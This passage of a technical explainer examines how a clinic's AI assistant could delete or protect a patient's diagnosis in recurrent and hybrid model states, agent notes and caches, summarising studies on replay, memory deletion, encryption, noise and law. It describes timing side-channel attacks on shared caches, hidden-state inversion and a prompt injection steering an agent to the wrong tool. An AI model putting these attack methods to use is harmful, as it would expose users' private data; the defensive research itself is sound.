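Ramesh tested 32 statements in Qwen3.5-4B, which uses the gated delta rule, following each statement once with about 90 tokens of text and once with about 530. Replay matched the never-stored state in all 64 cases. In the three recurrent layers examined, subtracting the carried-forward receipt left an average of 52% of the statement's effect after the shorter text and 58% after the longer one.

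The study also covered Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7, with 12 test configurations for each. Ramesh recorded predictions before running these models. As expected, when the later inputs were held fixed, tracking decay was enough to carry a receipt forward in Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1, while RWKV-7 needed the full calculation. When the runs computed their own later inputs, replay exactly reproduced the state each model would have had if the statement had never been stored, but subtraction failed to do so in all three models.

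Before subtraction, the two models without attention, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, gave the secret a higher probability than in the never-stored session. After subtraction, its probability per token unexpectedly fell below the never-stored level, to about 0.8 times that level in Mamba-2 and 0.7 times in RWKV-7. An unusually low probability could also reveal that something had been deleted, but Ramesh did not test an attack that looks for low scores.

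Rounding in the model's weights doesn't explain the failure of subtraction. The main Kimi test used weights stored at 8 bits per number. In eight conversations with the original 16-bit weights, subtraction still left 65% to 82% of the statement's effect on the recurrent matrices.

### What replay costs

How long replay takes depends mainly on how much text follows the statement. Ramesh timed deletions from a 128-record conversation on a Mac Studio desktop computer. Deleting the newest record required no replay. Replaying everything after the oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as the 6.77 seconds needed to rebuild the whole state. Ramesh ran each timing once, and the times don't include finding the statement or loading the checkpoint.

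Kimi Linear processed text at 1.32 milliseconds per token. At that rate, replaying 2,000 tokens of the clinic's chat would take less than three seconds. Replaying 200,000 later tokens in an agent session would take about 4.4 minutes, and probably longer because attention slows down as the text grows.

Each checkpoint of the recurrent state and convolution history takes 41.4 MiB, regardless of the conversation's length. An operator can save fewer checkpoints if it accepts a slightly longer replay. For the same 128-record conversation, the trade-off is:

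| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| At every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 seconds |
| At every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 seconds |
| At every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 seconds |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 seconds |

The times for the less frequent checkpoints are estimates. Keeping every sixteenth checkpoint cuts storage by a factor of about 14 and adds 0.4 seconds to the average deletion. The storage figures leave out the KV cache. A hybrid model can reuse the cache entries from before the statement because the statement did not affect them.

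Subtraction was less accurate than replay and took more storage and time. To carry a receipt forward on request, Ramesh saved 481 KiB of data for every later token, so after about 88 tokens this log was larger than a checkpoint. Processing the log took 9.4 milliseconds per token, about seven times as long as reading the text again. Updating receipts continuously might reduce the storage and time needed, but the study didn't test this.

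A saved receipt also creates a privacy risk because it separates much of the diagnosis's effect from the rest of the conversation, which could make it easier to check a suspected diagnosis. A checkpoint saved before the statement is unaffected by it but may contain other private facts.

### Faster edits that don't restore the state

Operators may still want to avoid replay when a session changes often. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (Xu, 2026) describes a memory system for game characters built on a version of Qwen3.6-27B. When a character's knowledge changes, the system removes the old record's entries from the KV cache, adds the new record at the end and continues from the existing recurrent state. Eight updates took 3.48 seconds, compared with an estimated 81.64 seconds for rebuilding the memory each time.

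This is similar to masking, and the old record can still influence the character. Xu warns that the method cannot guarantee that a model has forgotten secrets or personal information. A trace of an outdated belief about who owns a sword may be acceptable in a game, but the clinic has promised to remove a diagnosis, and a remaining trace would break that promise.

Attention-only models also need replay for exact deletion, because cache entries after the statement were computed with the statement in view. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, trained a small add-on that replaces the statement's cache entries with new ones designed to counteract its influence on later text. They tested it by putting two numbers under the same label, deleting one and asking for the number that remained. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer in these proportions of cases:

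| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the cache entries and close the gap | 3% |
| Tell the model to ignore the deleted number | 51% |
| Use the trained replacement entries | 100% |
| Recompute everything after the deleted number | 100% |

The model answered 90% to 94% of questions about long documents correctly with the trained method, compared with 100% with recomputation. Li and colleagues aimed to reproduce the model's behaviour, not its exact cache, and the deleted text still influences the later entries. They did not test whether an attacker could detect this influence, and they tested only attention models, so it is unclear whether a similar add-on could correct a recurrent state.

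### Whether newer erase gates help

Gated DeltaNet-2, the newer design by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, splits the write strength $b_t$ into separate gates for erasing and writing, as mentioned earlier. With $e_t$ for the erase gate and $w_t$ for the write gate, the update is

$$S_t = \big(I - k_t (e_t \odot k_t)^{\top}\big)\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^{\top}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors component by component. The erase gate has a separate number for each component of the key, and the write gate has one for each component of the value. If every number in both gates equals $b_t$, the rule becomes KDA.

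The erase gate removes content associated with the current token's key to make room for the current token's value. It does not let an operator select an old statement for deletion. If the patient later types "ignore what I said about epilepsy", some keys in that message may resemble those of the original statement, and the layer may weaken the old association by an amount that depends on the model's learned gates. Even erasing everything along the original key would not be enough, because later messages can move part of the diagnosis's effect elsewhere in the state, as the appointment message did in the two-number example.

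The receipt criterion also stays the same, because the new rule still has the form $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t$. The layer computes both gates from the current token's internal vector, which in upper layers can depend on the earlier diagnosis, so the diagnosis can still change later updates and produce $F$ terms that a receipt doesn't include.

Better control over erasing may even help a model keep an early fact. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on finding one item among several similar ones in a text of about 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 found the right item 37.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for KDA and 27.8% for the original Gated DeltaNet. The researchers did not test deletion, so a clinic using a model with these gates should still plan to replay the conversation.

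## Forgetting in agents that also keep summaries, plans and caches

The replay described so far cleans the model's state but keeps the model's later replies word for word, so any reply that repeats the diagnosis puts it back into the new state. This is a bigger problem for agents, which run for days, write notes for themselves and operate other software. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads "I have epilepsy" and by evening has written a summary of the day, saved "patient should not drive" to a memory file and planned to book a taxi. Cleaning the recurrent state leaves the summary, the memory file and the plan in place, and the assistant will read them again.

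### Copies that the agent writes itself

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a user telling an assistant a new door code. The assistant puts the code in its summary of the day, and a week later it writes a user profile from that summary. Deleting the original message leaves the summary and the profile in place. When they planted 35 secrets in long conversations, a small model copied 14 of them exactly into its notes. They also found that when Mem0, an open-source memory system for agents, deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

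Stored text can reveal a deleted fact without repeating it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, deleted the messages that mentioned Paris from a chat with Google's Gemini, but the remaining replies still implied that the user lived there. Showing the model only recent messages did not solve the problem. With a window of five messages, the first message influenced the fourth, which influenced the eighth after the first had left the window.

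*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* found that agents almost never completely satisfied requests to forget. Many requests don't change the memories already stored, because a basic retrieval system saves the request like any other message and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. With one OpenAI model, Mem0 forgot only 8.5% of the facts it should have, and when it failed, its answers usually stated the fact verbatim. LangMem forgot 37.9% but kept only 20% of the unrelated facts tested. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, asking a model to forget facts raised its accuracy on them from 89% to 95%, possibly because each request repeated the fact.

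*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Workday, measured how often private text survives in an agent's summaries after the original messages are edited to remove it. Deployment-time memorization is what an agent's memory system stores about its users, as opposed to what the model learned in training. The researchers planted random codes in chat histories, then deleted them from the original messages. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, they could still extract a code from the summaries about 21% of the time, the same rate as with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries, deleting them or blacking out the codes in them all reduced this to zero. But the deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and it searched for exact codes, so it would have missed paraphrases. A diagnosis is much easier to paraphrase than a random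 code.

### The session as a machine

To remove every derived copy, the clinic needs a definition of success that covers the whole agent. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, compare the agent with a twin that never received the fact. They treat a session as a deterministic machine:

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

$R_t$ is everything the agent carries forward after step $t$, including its cache, notes and unfinished plans. The input $o_t$ comes from outside, for example a user, a tool or a memory file. $F$ is the model together with the software that runs it. If the randomness is fixed, the same inputs produce the same session.

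Suppose the fact arrives at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps. The twin gets the same inputs, except that step $\tau$ lacks the fact. Both agents start in the same state and receive the same inputs through step $\tau - 1$, so their states are identical until then. The twin can therefore reuse the real agent's computation for those steps instead of repeating it.

From step $\tau$ onwards, every step reads a state that the fact may have changed. The fact about epilepsy might not have influenced a note about parking written at step 90, but proving this would require tracing the influence of individual tokens through the model. An operator who can't do that has to treat everything from step $\tau$ onwards as tainted.

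This gives a minimum cost for exact forgetting. Assume the operator can only look up stored states or run $F$ for another step. In the worst case, no stored state from step $\tau$ onwards matches the twin's, so the operator has to start from step $\tau - 1$ or earlier and run at least

$$T - (\tau - 1) = T - \tau + 1$$

steps. In a 100-step session with the fact at step 81, the first 80 steps are reusable. The operator redoes steps 81 to 100, which is 20 steps instead of 100. If the fact arrived at step 2, the operator would have to redo 99.

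Yao and colleagues reach this minimum with selective replay. The software records which inputs and notes went into each new item and uses this record to find where the fact entered. It then restores the state from just before that point and feeds in the later inputs without the fact, while the agent writes new replies, summaries and plans. Ramesh calls this causal regeneration but did not attempt it. Selective replay would therefore let the assistant reconsider a taxi recommendation that Ramesh's replay keeps.

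### Auditing the ways to forget

Yao and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B through 280 sessions based on three agent benchmarks. In each session, the model read a private fact and then used it in an answer, summary or plan. The table shows how often the fact appeared in a later answer, tool call or saved note.

| Method | Personal facts | Tool results | Workplace and travel tasks | Average tokens recomputed |
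|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 55 |
| Redact the source, keep derived notes | 84% | 94% | 39% | 200 |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36 |
| Restart without the fact | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,235 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 133 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference because the running session had already used it. In the last benchmark, telling the agent to forget seemed to work only because the later tasks gave it no reason to mention the fact. When the researchers asked six questions in each of 90 sessions, including "what were you told to forget?", at least one question drew out the fact in every session.

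Yao and colleagues questioned an agent about facts it had read during the session and found that the facts were still available. This resembles the 2024 finding in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* that models switched to "forgot" only in the last layer, although that study tested facts from the models' training. Yao and colleagues did not examine the agent's layers, so their results do not show where the model kept the facts.

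After redaction, an agent can still act on the removed information without mentioning it, which a word search can't detect. In another test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrew that preference. After source redaction, the agent still avoided that provider in 80% of episodes, without ever giving the reason. An agent that had never received the preference avoided it in 32%, so the redacted preference accounts for roughly 48 percentage points. After memory deletion or an instruction to forget, the agent that had received the preference avoided the provider in every episode. Similarly, the clinic's assistant could stop mentioning epilepsy but keep suggesting taxis.

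Deleting everything derived from the fact stopped the leaks but also removed notes that the twin would have had, so the agent's later actions differed from the twin's. Selective replay avoided both problems and, with the randomness fixed, matched the restarted agent token for token in all 450 samples.

Replay recomputed about one-ninth as many tokens as a full restart, but ordinary prefix caching provides most of that reduction. A restart that reused the cache from before the fact recomputed 202 tokens. Replay reduced this to 133 by rereading the later turns that did not depend on the fact instead of generating them again. The test told the software which turns these were, and half of the later turns were independent by design. When every later turn depended on the fact, replay took as much computation as a restart with prefix caching.

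### From attention caches to recurrent states

All the models in this audit use attention. Their KV cache can be cut at any token, so returning to step $\tau - 1$ takes almost no storage. The proof doesn't depend on attention and should apply to a recurrent model too, if the operator has a complete state from before the fact appeared.

A recurrent state can't be cut back to an earlier point, so forgetting a fact requires a checkpoint from before the fact. *HiState* (2026) explains that without one, the system has to recompute the beginning of the session even if the attention entries for it are still usable. If the session has $T$ steps and the last checkpoint before the fact is at step $c$, replay takes $T - c$ steps. In the 100-step session, replay takes 20 steps from a checkpoint at step 80 and 40 from one at step 60. With no earlier checkpoint, the operator has to redo all 100.

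*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang saves a checkpoint every 8,192 tokens by default. For Qwen3.5-4B, each checkpoint takes about 49 MiB, roughly 1,500 times as much as one token's KV cache entries. If a fact arrives just before the next checkpoint, replay has to cover almost 8,192 extra tokens, which would add about 11 seconds at the speed Ramesh measured for Kimi Linear.

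llama.cpp saves checkpoints where user messages begin or end and near the end of a prompt, according to *Tandem* (2026). This suits a diagnosis that the patient types, since there may be a checkpoint just before it. A fact that arrives in a tool result, midway through a long series of agent actions, could be much further from one. llama.cpp also keeps only a limited number of checkpoints, so the one the clinic needs may no longer exist.

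Liu and colleagues propose storing a sample of the inputs to the recurrent layers and rebuilding an approximate state from the most recent of them. Their method relies on older text having faded from the state, and it retained 91.4% to 100% of normal quality on average. They did not study deletion. If the software used only inputs from before the diagnosis, the rebuilt state would contain nothing about the diagnosis, although it would only approximate the original state. Later inputs wouldn't be safe to use, because the model computed them with the diagnosis in its context.

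Nobody appears to have tested full agent replay on a recurrent model. Ramesh showed that replay can restore the state exactly, and Yao and colleagues showed that an agent can regenerate its notes and plans. The two methods should work together, but confirming this requires a test that covers the recurrent state, the KV cache and the notes at once.

### Tracking what came from what

Some systems use the same kind of dependency record to delete derived text without regenerating it. Ohrimenko's DeLLM gives the model at most five relevant past messages for each reply and records which ones it used. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through another reply. In tests with invented personal facts, accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, while accuracy on the remaining facts stayed at 100%. Deleting messages found by similarity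 search could remove the target facts about as well, but accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

Ameur and colleagues use encryption keys instead. Their system, Linera, computes the key for each note from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. Destroying the key for one message makes every note derived from it unreadable, even in a backup. In their largest test, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with Linera.

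Both systems can delete a lot of harmless text. If a note draws on $f$ messages and users delete a random fraction $p$ of all messages, the chance that the note survives is roughly

$$(1-p)^f$$

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on 100 messages has about a 37% chance of surviving, compared with 96% for a note based on four. In the Linera tests, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of notes when the model wrote them from whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four turns at a time. The system can regenerate lost notes from the remaining text.

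A short prompt is not enough to limit what a recurrent model's note depends on, because everything earlier in the session can influence the model's running state. The clinic should write each lasting note in a fresh session that contains only the messages the note needs.

### Repairing only part of the cache

KVEraser, the trained add-on by Li and colleagues, offers a faster approximate repair for attention models. It suits agents that discover too late that a web page or instruction file was malicious. The add-on builds its replacement cache entries from the unwanted passage and the text before it, and leaves the later entries unchanged. If the passage occupies positions $m$ to $n$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the intended effect is approximately

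$$\sum_{j=m}^{n} \hat w_j \hat v_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j=n+1}^{T} (\tilde w_j \tilde v_j - w_j v_j)$$

Each $w$ is an attention weight and each $v$ is a value vector. The left side contains the replacement entries, and the right side is the difference between what the later entries would contribute without the passage and what they contribute now. Li and colleagues offer this as intuition. In training, they reward the add-on when the model writes what it would have written without the passage.

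KVEraser's running time depends mainly on the length of the passage being erased, not on how much text follows it. When the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's time rose by 29.6%, while full recomputation took 17.6 times as long as before. In a test where the passage told an agent to use the wrong tool, full recomputation restored the right choice more often than KVEraser but took 10.7 times as long.

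When Yao and colleagues removed only the fact's own entries, without replacing them, the agent still leaked the fact in up to 93% of sessions, and its actions ended up further from the twin's than if nothing had been removed. KVEraser leaves the summaries the agent has already written unchanged. Each copy of the diagnosis would need its own repair, and Li and colleagues tested only one continuous passage at a time.

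### What replay can't undo

Exact replay works only if the agent has done nothing irreversible since it received the fact. Yao and colleagues simulate consequential tool calls during replay, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice. But replay can't recall the first email, and the recipient's copy may still contain the diagnosis.

Replay can also leave the agent's state inconsistent with the world. Suppose the assistant booked a taxi because of the diagnosis. In the replayed session, it might reserve a parking space instead, even though the taxi is still coming. The clinic would have to cancel the taxi or tell the assistant about it, preferably without giving the reason for the booking.

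Other systems keep their own records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that ChatGPT users have to delete memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately. For the clinic, these records could include the taxi company's booking, data on the mail server and the clinic's own tool logs. Whether the law requires the clinic to erase them is a separate question.

People's later messages are also difficult to correct. If the patient wrote "I'll take the taxi, then" after the assistant's advice, the software can remove the word "epilepsy" elsewhere but can't reconstruct what the patient would have written without that advice. Other messages may imply the diagnosis, for example by mentioning a seizure drug. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether agents could use related entries to answer questions about deleted facts. One memory system, LightMem, still answered 94% of questions when it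 could assemble the fact from other entries, but only 30% when it had to follow a chain of relationships.

Ohrimenko suggests showing the user every message the system plans to delete and why. The clinic could add to that list the later messages that hint at the diagnosis and every outside action taken since the diagnosis appeared. The patient could then choose what else to remove, and staff could contact the taxi company or the email's recipient.

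## Protecting a state that has to be kept

Replay removes a statement that the patient has withdrawn. But the patient usually wants the clinic's assistant to remember yesterday's conversation, so the clinic has to keep the state and protect it. The right safeguard depends on the observer. Encrypting the disk guards against someone who steals it, and separating customers' caches guards against a customer who times the service's replies, but neither safeguard replaces the other.

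### Timing attacks on shared caches

If serving software reuses stored states across users, response times can reveal what someone else typed. Suppose every session at the clinic starts with the same instructions, and one patient's first message is "I have epilepsy and need an appointment". If another user sends the same message soon afterwards, the server has already done most of the processing, so the reply starts sooner than usual.

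*Mirage* (2026) describes the general form of the test. The attacker sends a known beginning, a guess at what follows and some filler, then measures the time to the first token. A fast reply suggests that the guess matches cached text, so the attacker keeps it and guesses the next piece. Serving order can give the same signal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CACHEPRUNE* that some servers prioritize requests with cached text, so an attacker can send several guesses and see which gets a reply first.

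Caching can shorten response times a lot. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a cached request took 22% as long as an uncached one to produce its first token when the shared beginning was 2,119 tokens long, and 37% as long when it was 1,447. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two earlier attacks that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), queueing on a busy server makes the time difference harder to detect. A clinic that tests its service only at midday, when the server is busy, could therefore miss a leak that is detectable at night.

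Luo and colleagues doubt that such attacks are practical against software that matches text only in full blocks, typically of 16 tokens. An attacker with no idea of the text would have to guess all 16 tokens at once, with about 100,000 possibilities for each, which rules out a blind search. But an attacker who suspects a particular sentence and knows the text around it can still test the whole block.

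### Separate caches

The operator could delay fast replies until they look like slow ones. Chu and colleagues argue that this would slow replies a lot, because some uncached requests take very long and the delay has to cover those too. Such a delay would cancel most of the benefit of caching.

Giving each user a separate cache removes the signal between users and still speeds up each user's own conversation. How much slower this is than a shared cache depends on how much text users have in common. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separation made the wait for the first token 2.3% to 8.9% longer on Llama-2-13B and 8.3% to 38.9% longer on Llama-2-70B. In multi-turn chats with newer, larger models, it made the wait 50% longer on Qwen3-235B and 118% longer on DeepSeek-R1.

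A simple way to separate users is to put an identifier at the start of the prompt, because any early difference prevents a match with a stored state. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that this isolates users almost completely but ends reuse across requests. An identifier that stays the same for one patient should still allow reuse within that patient's session. The identifier should be random and secret, since an attacker who controls the whole prompt could otherwise copy it.

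Separate caches stop other customers from using this timing signal, but they don't stop the operator, a thief, or someone who opens the patient's own account.

### Sharing only harmless text

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, recovers some of the lost speed by sharing only text that looks harmless. It marks every new cache entry as private, then checks the text in the background with pattern rules, a small language model and, if the small model is unsure, the main model. Entries that pass become available to everyone. In the multi-turn tests, this cut the extra wait from 50% to 12% on Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1.

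The detector is the weak point. The small model classified about 97% of simple test prompts correctly, but only about half of the longer ones where context made the text sensitive. The main model did much better on the longer prompts, but it receives only the cases that the small model was unsure about, so it can't correct the small model's confident mistakes.

SafeKV also monitors for probing and makes an entry private again when its use looks suspicious. The paper is inconsistent about what triggers this, giving a sudden spread across many accounts in one passage and many hits from few accounts in another. An operator would need to detect both patterns. Even then, the safeguard reacts only after some probes have succeeded, and an attacker may need only a few to test a single suspected diagnosis.

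CachePrune, by Wu and colleagues, shares the segments between sensitive tokens but not the sensitive tokens themselves. In their tests, an attacker with unlimited probes recovered none of the marked tokens directly, but guessed 2.2% exactly and 6.4% in meaning from the surrounding text. Tokens that the detector missed leaked. A detector that looks for names and account numbers could easily miss "I have epilepsy", so the clinic would need the stricter setting, which treats everything a user types as private.

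CachePrune produced the first token up to 4.5 times as fast as a server with no sharing. That comparison favors CachePrune because the baseline reused nothing, even within one user's session, and the researchers first filled the cache with near-copies of the test prompts.

Neither team tested a recurrent model. CachePrune leaves out the entries for particular tokens, so in its present form it could not work on a recurrent state, which has no separate entries for tokens. SafeKV's labels could apply to whole checkpoints, but each checkpoint reflects everything before it, so one private sentence would make every later checkpoint private. The clinic could share the checkpoint taken after its standard instructions and keep the rest separate.

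Widely spaced checkpoints should make timing attacks harder, because a hybrid model can resume only from a saved state and the attacker would have to guess all the text up to that point. Saving a checkpoint at the end of each user message would remove much of this protection.

### Clearing memory before reuse

Keeping caches separate also requires that the server not pass one user's leftover values to another, which happened in some of the state corruption bugs described earlier. vLLM's fix for hybrid models prevents this by overwriting attention blocks with zeros before reuse, which takes about 1% of a large prefill step.

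Anyone who can inspect the GPU's memory can still read the old numbers in a block until the block is reused. To prevent this, a service should clear a state as soon as it drops the last cached copy. There appears to be no published measurement of how long this takes for recurrent states, but a GPU that writes 2 terabytes per second could clear the 75 MiB state of Qwen3.8-27B in about 0.04 milliseconds. Clearing GPU memory doesn't affect copies in main memory, on disk or in backups.

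### Encrypting and scrambling stored states

Ordinary encryption protects a state on disk or on the network from anyone without the key. Luo and colleagues measured 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte for AES, the standard method, which is nearly as long as the model took to compute the cache from scratch. Their test code was not optimised, so optimised code should be much faster. Even at their rate, a 75 MiB recurrent checkpoint would take about a quarter of a second, a negligible delay for a session that resumes the next morning. The clinic would also have to encrypt the KV cache, the convolution history and the index of token IDs.

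Encryption leaves the state exposed during use, because the server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. Encryption also fails if a thief takes the key along with the disk.

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak for services that move cache entries too often to encrypt them each time. It answers the attacks on the KV cache described earlier by scrambling each block of keys as follows, and values in the same way:

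$$K' = G\,\Pi\,(K + A)\,M$$

$K$ has one row for each token in the block. $A$ is a secret mask, and $\Pi$ puts the rows in a new random order for every block. $G$ and $M$ are secret matrices; $G$ mixes the rows and $M$ mixes the columns. To use the block, the server reverses $G$ and subtracts the mask, whose large numbers show how the rows moved. It can leave the rows shuffled because attention gives the same result in any order, and it can leave $M$ in place because the modified model weights cancel its effect.

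Without the shuffle, an attacker could submit chosen prompts, subtract their scrambled blocks and solve for $G$ and $M$. Shuffling 16 rows multiplies the work by 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³. With KV-Cloak on, the attacks recovered essentially nothing, and the models' accuracy did not fall. KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte.

KV-Cloak is meant to protect against a provider who can read the external cache but not the GPU's working values. It depends on secret matrices that stay in protected hardware. Luo and colleagues have not adapted it to models that use low-precision integers. Its resistance to known attacks also provides less assurance than the long public scrutiny behind AES.

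A recurrent state has no token rows to reorder, so the shuffle has no equivalent there, but the rest could carry over. Under the gated delta rule, a layer could work on a rotated state $USV$, where $U$ and $V$ are secret rotations, by rotating each key, query and value to match. An arbitrary $U$ would not work with KDA's separate decays.

But a fixed rotation would be poor protection against the probes that Fu and colleagues used. A ridge classifier that reads a whole head makes the same predictions after a rotation if it is trained on rotated examples. An insider could produce those examples by opening sessions with invented diagnoses and reading the rotated states. Ordinary encryption is the better choice for stored recurrent states.

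### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it. The processor runs the service in a protected environment that the machine's owner can't look into, and it can prove to a client which software is running (attestation). According to *OTRO* (2026), NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also support this, and the main alternatives, which compute on encrypted or divided data, are too slow for live conversation.

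According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a privileged operator can normally read prompts, replies and the KV cache in main memory and on the links between chips. With confidential computing on, the data stays encrypted in the processor, on those links and in GPU memory. OTRO describes the GPU's memory as isolated rather than encrypted, so a clinic worried about physical access should check what its hardware does.

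The Blackwell benchmark reports nearly normal speed after tuning. Much of the overhead comes from moving data. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that every transfer needs extra copies between trusted and untrusted memory, and that the relative overhead falls as batches and prompts grow. Earlier research cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found that transfers between the processor and GPU were an important source of overhead. A service that often moves checkpoints out of the GPU should therefore slow down more than one that keeps them there.

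Those moves can also end the protection. Luo and colleagues note that fast services deliberately store the KV cache outside the protected environment, where the provider can read it. A recurrent checkpoint in the same store would be just as exposed unless the software encrypted it first. Confidential computing also does not stop someone from learning about the patient through response times or the assistant's replies, and encrypting memory does not by itself hide a chip's power use.

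### Adding noise

Another idea is to change the state a little before storing it, so that the model can still use it but a thief can't read it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested this on attention models by adding random noise to a single token vector from one layer. The attacker had a large bank of candidate texts and picked the text whose vector best matched the noisy vector.

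Bell looked for a noise setting that kept the model moderately useful and the text moderately private. The model had to choose the same next token as it did without noise at least half the time, and the best attacker had to identify the right text no more than half the time. None of the 1,536 noise settings met both conditions, even when the first requirement was lowered to 20%.

Bell added noise in directions that distinguish texts from one another but matter less for predicting the next token. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who chose the nearest candidate then succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% under other noise that did the same damage to predictions. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise succeeded every time, and the damage to predictions was already severe.

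In the earlier two-number example, the final state was (2.64, 0.52) with the diagnosis and (−0.24, 2.68) without it. Suppose the clinic adds strong noise to the first number only, and the patient's stored state becomes (−5.36, 0.52). This is 8.0 from the true state and 5.6 from the state without the diagnosis, so an attacker who picks the nearest candidate gets the wrong answer. But an attacker who knows that only the first number has noise ignores it and sees that the second exactly matches the state with the diagnosis.

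In general, the informed attacker gives less weight to noisier directions by scoring each candidate $h_c$ against the noisy vector $\tilde h$ with

$$(\tilde h - h_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde h - h_c)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much noise each direction received. Spreading the noise over all directions has a limit too. Bell proved that

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\rho^2 d}{2\kappa}$$

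Here $d$ is the number of components in the vector, $\kappa$ is the damage to predictions that the operator accepts, and $\Delta$ is any difference between two vectors that changes predictions by no more than a limit set by $\rho$. All $d$ directions share the same noise budget, so at least one of them gets no more than $2\kappa/d$. A difference in that direction is therefore easier to detect when the vector has more components. The theorem covers some differences that no pair of real texts would produce, so it doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 settings failed.

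Bell also tried to reconstruct 32-token texts from a single GPT-2 vector. A decoder trained on 500,000 examples recovered none of them exactly, even without noise, and got only 7.8% of tokens right. A similar decoder given one vector for each token recovered 94% of the texts exactly. The failure with a single vector is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially since attackers could use one to pick the right text from a bank of candidates. Bell did not test a recurrent state, which is also a single summary of many tokens but is far larger.

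The most protective noise was larger in components that had less effect on predictions. At high strength, it held the best attacker to at most 0.1% on every model and layer tested and reduced the per-token decoder's exact recoveries to zero, but the model's output was no longer useful. Bell got further by training a new type of model that predicts from only a narrow part of its internal vector. This reached the moderate range, but at 90 million parameters it made the correct next token roughly five to six times less probable on average.

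Luo and colleagues got a similar result when they added noise to the KV cache. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the noise cut the model's score on a reading test from 0.457 to 0.258, while their strongest attack still recovered nearly all the text. No comparable test appears to exist for recurrent states. The clinic should not rely on noise to protect those states either, particularly if it saves the same state several times with fresh noise, because a thief could average the copies to reduce the noise.

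### Why four-bit storage isn't protection

Serving software increasingly stores recurrent states at lower precision to save memory, a process called quantization. It might seem that a state with four bits per number instead of 32 must have lost most of the patient's details. But the methods exist to preserve what the model needs. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQUANT*, compared average scores on seven reasoning and coding tests:

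| How the state is stored | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per number | 80.60 | 61.52 |
| Plain rounding to 4 bits | 12.73 | 21.63 |
| STEPQuant, 4-bit setting | 80.51 | 58.52 |

STEPQuant gives more bits to the parts of the state that fade most slowly, because rounding errors last longest there. Those parts are also the most likely to hold a diagnosis from early in the conversation. With four-bit states, Qwen3.8-27B still found every planted fact in texts of 128,000 tokens, although its attention layers may have supplied the answers.

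In *PACE*, Haller, Laitenberger and Akbik (2026) got similar results by rounding the state only once every eight generated tokens and keeping a quarter of the heads at eight bits. With this method, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 87.3 on five tests, compared with 87.5 at full precision.

Plain rounding badly damages the model's answers, but the private facts may still be in the state. Fu and colleagues inferred private facts from even coarser readings. Storing four bits per number instead of 16 still leaves a quarter of the raw capacity estimated earlier, which is plenty. Rounding also does little to stop someone with a short list of suspected messages, who can run each one through the model, round the resulting state in the same way and compare it with the stored one.

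Quantization may even add to the clinic's exposure because, like PrefixChain's compression, it makes early checkpoints cheaper to keep.

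## Whether a stored state is personal data in law

Data protection law can oblige the clinic to limit, disclose, delete and protect what it stores, but only if the stored state counts as personal data. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the recurrent state of a language model. The general European rules indicate fairly clearly that the state is personal data when the clinic holds it. For other people who hold a copy, whether it is personal data depends on what else they have.

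### The European test

Under Article 4(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Under Recital 26, deciding whether someone is identifiable involves considering all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here the clinic.

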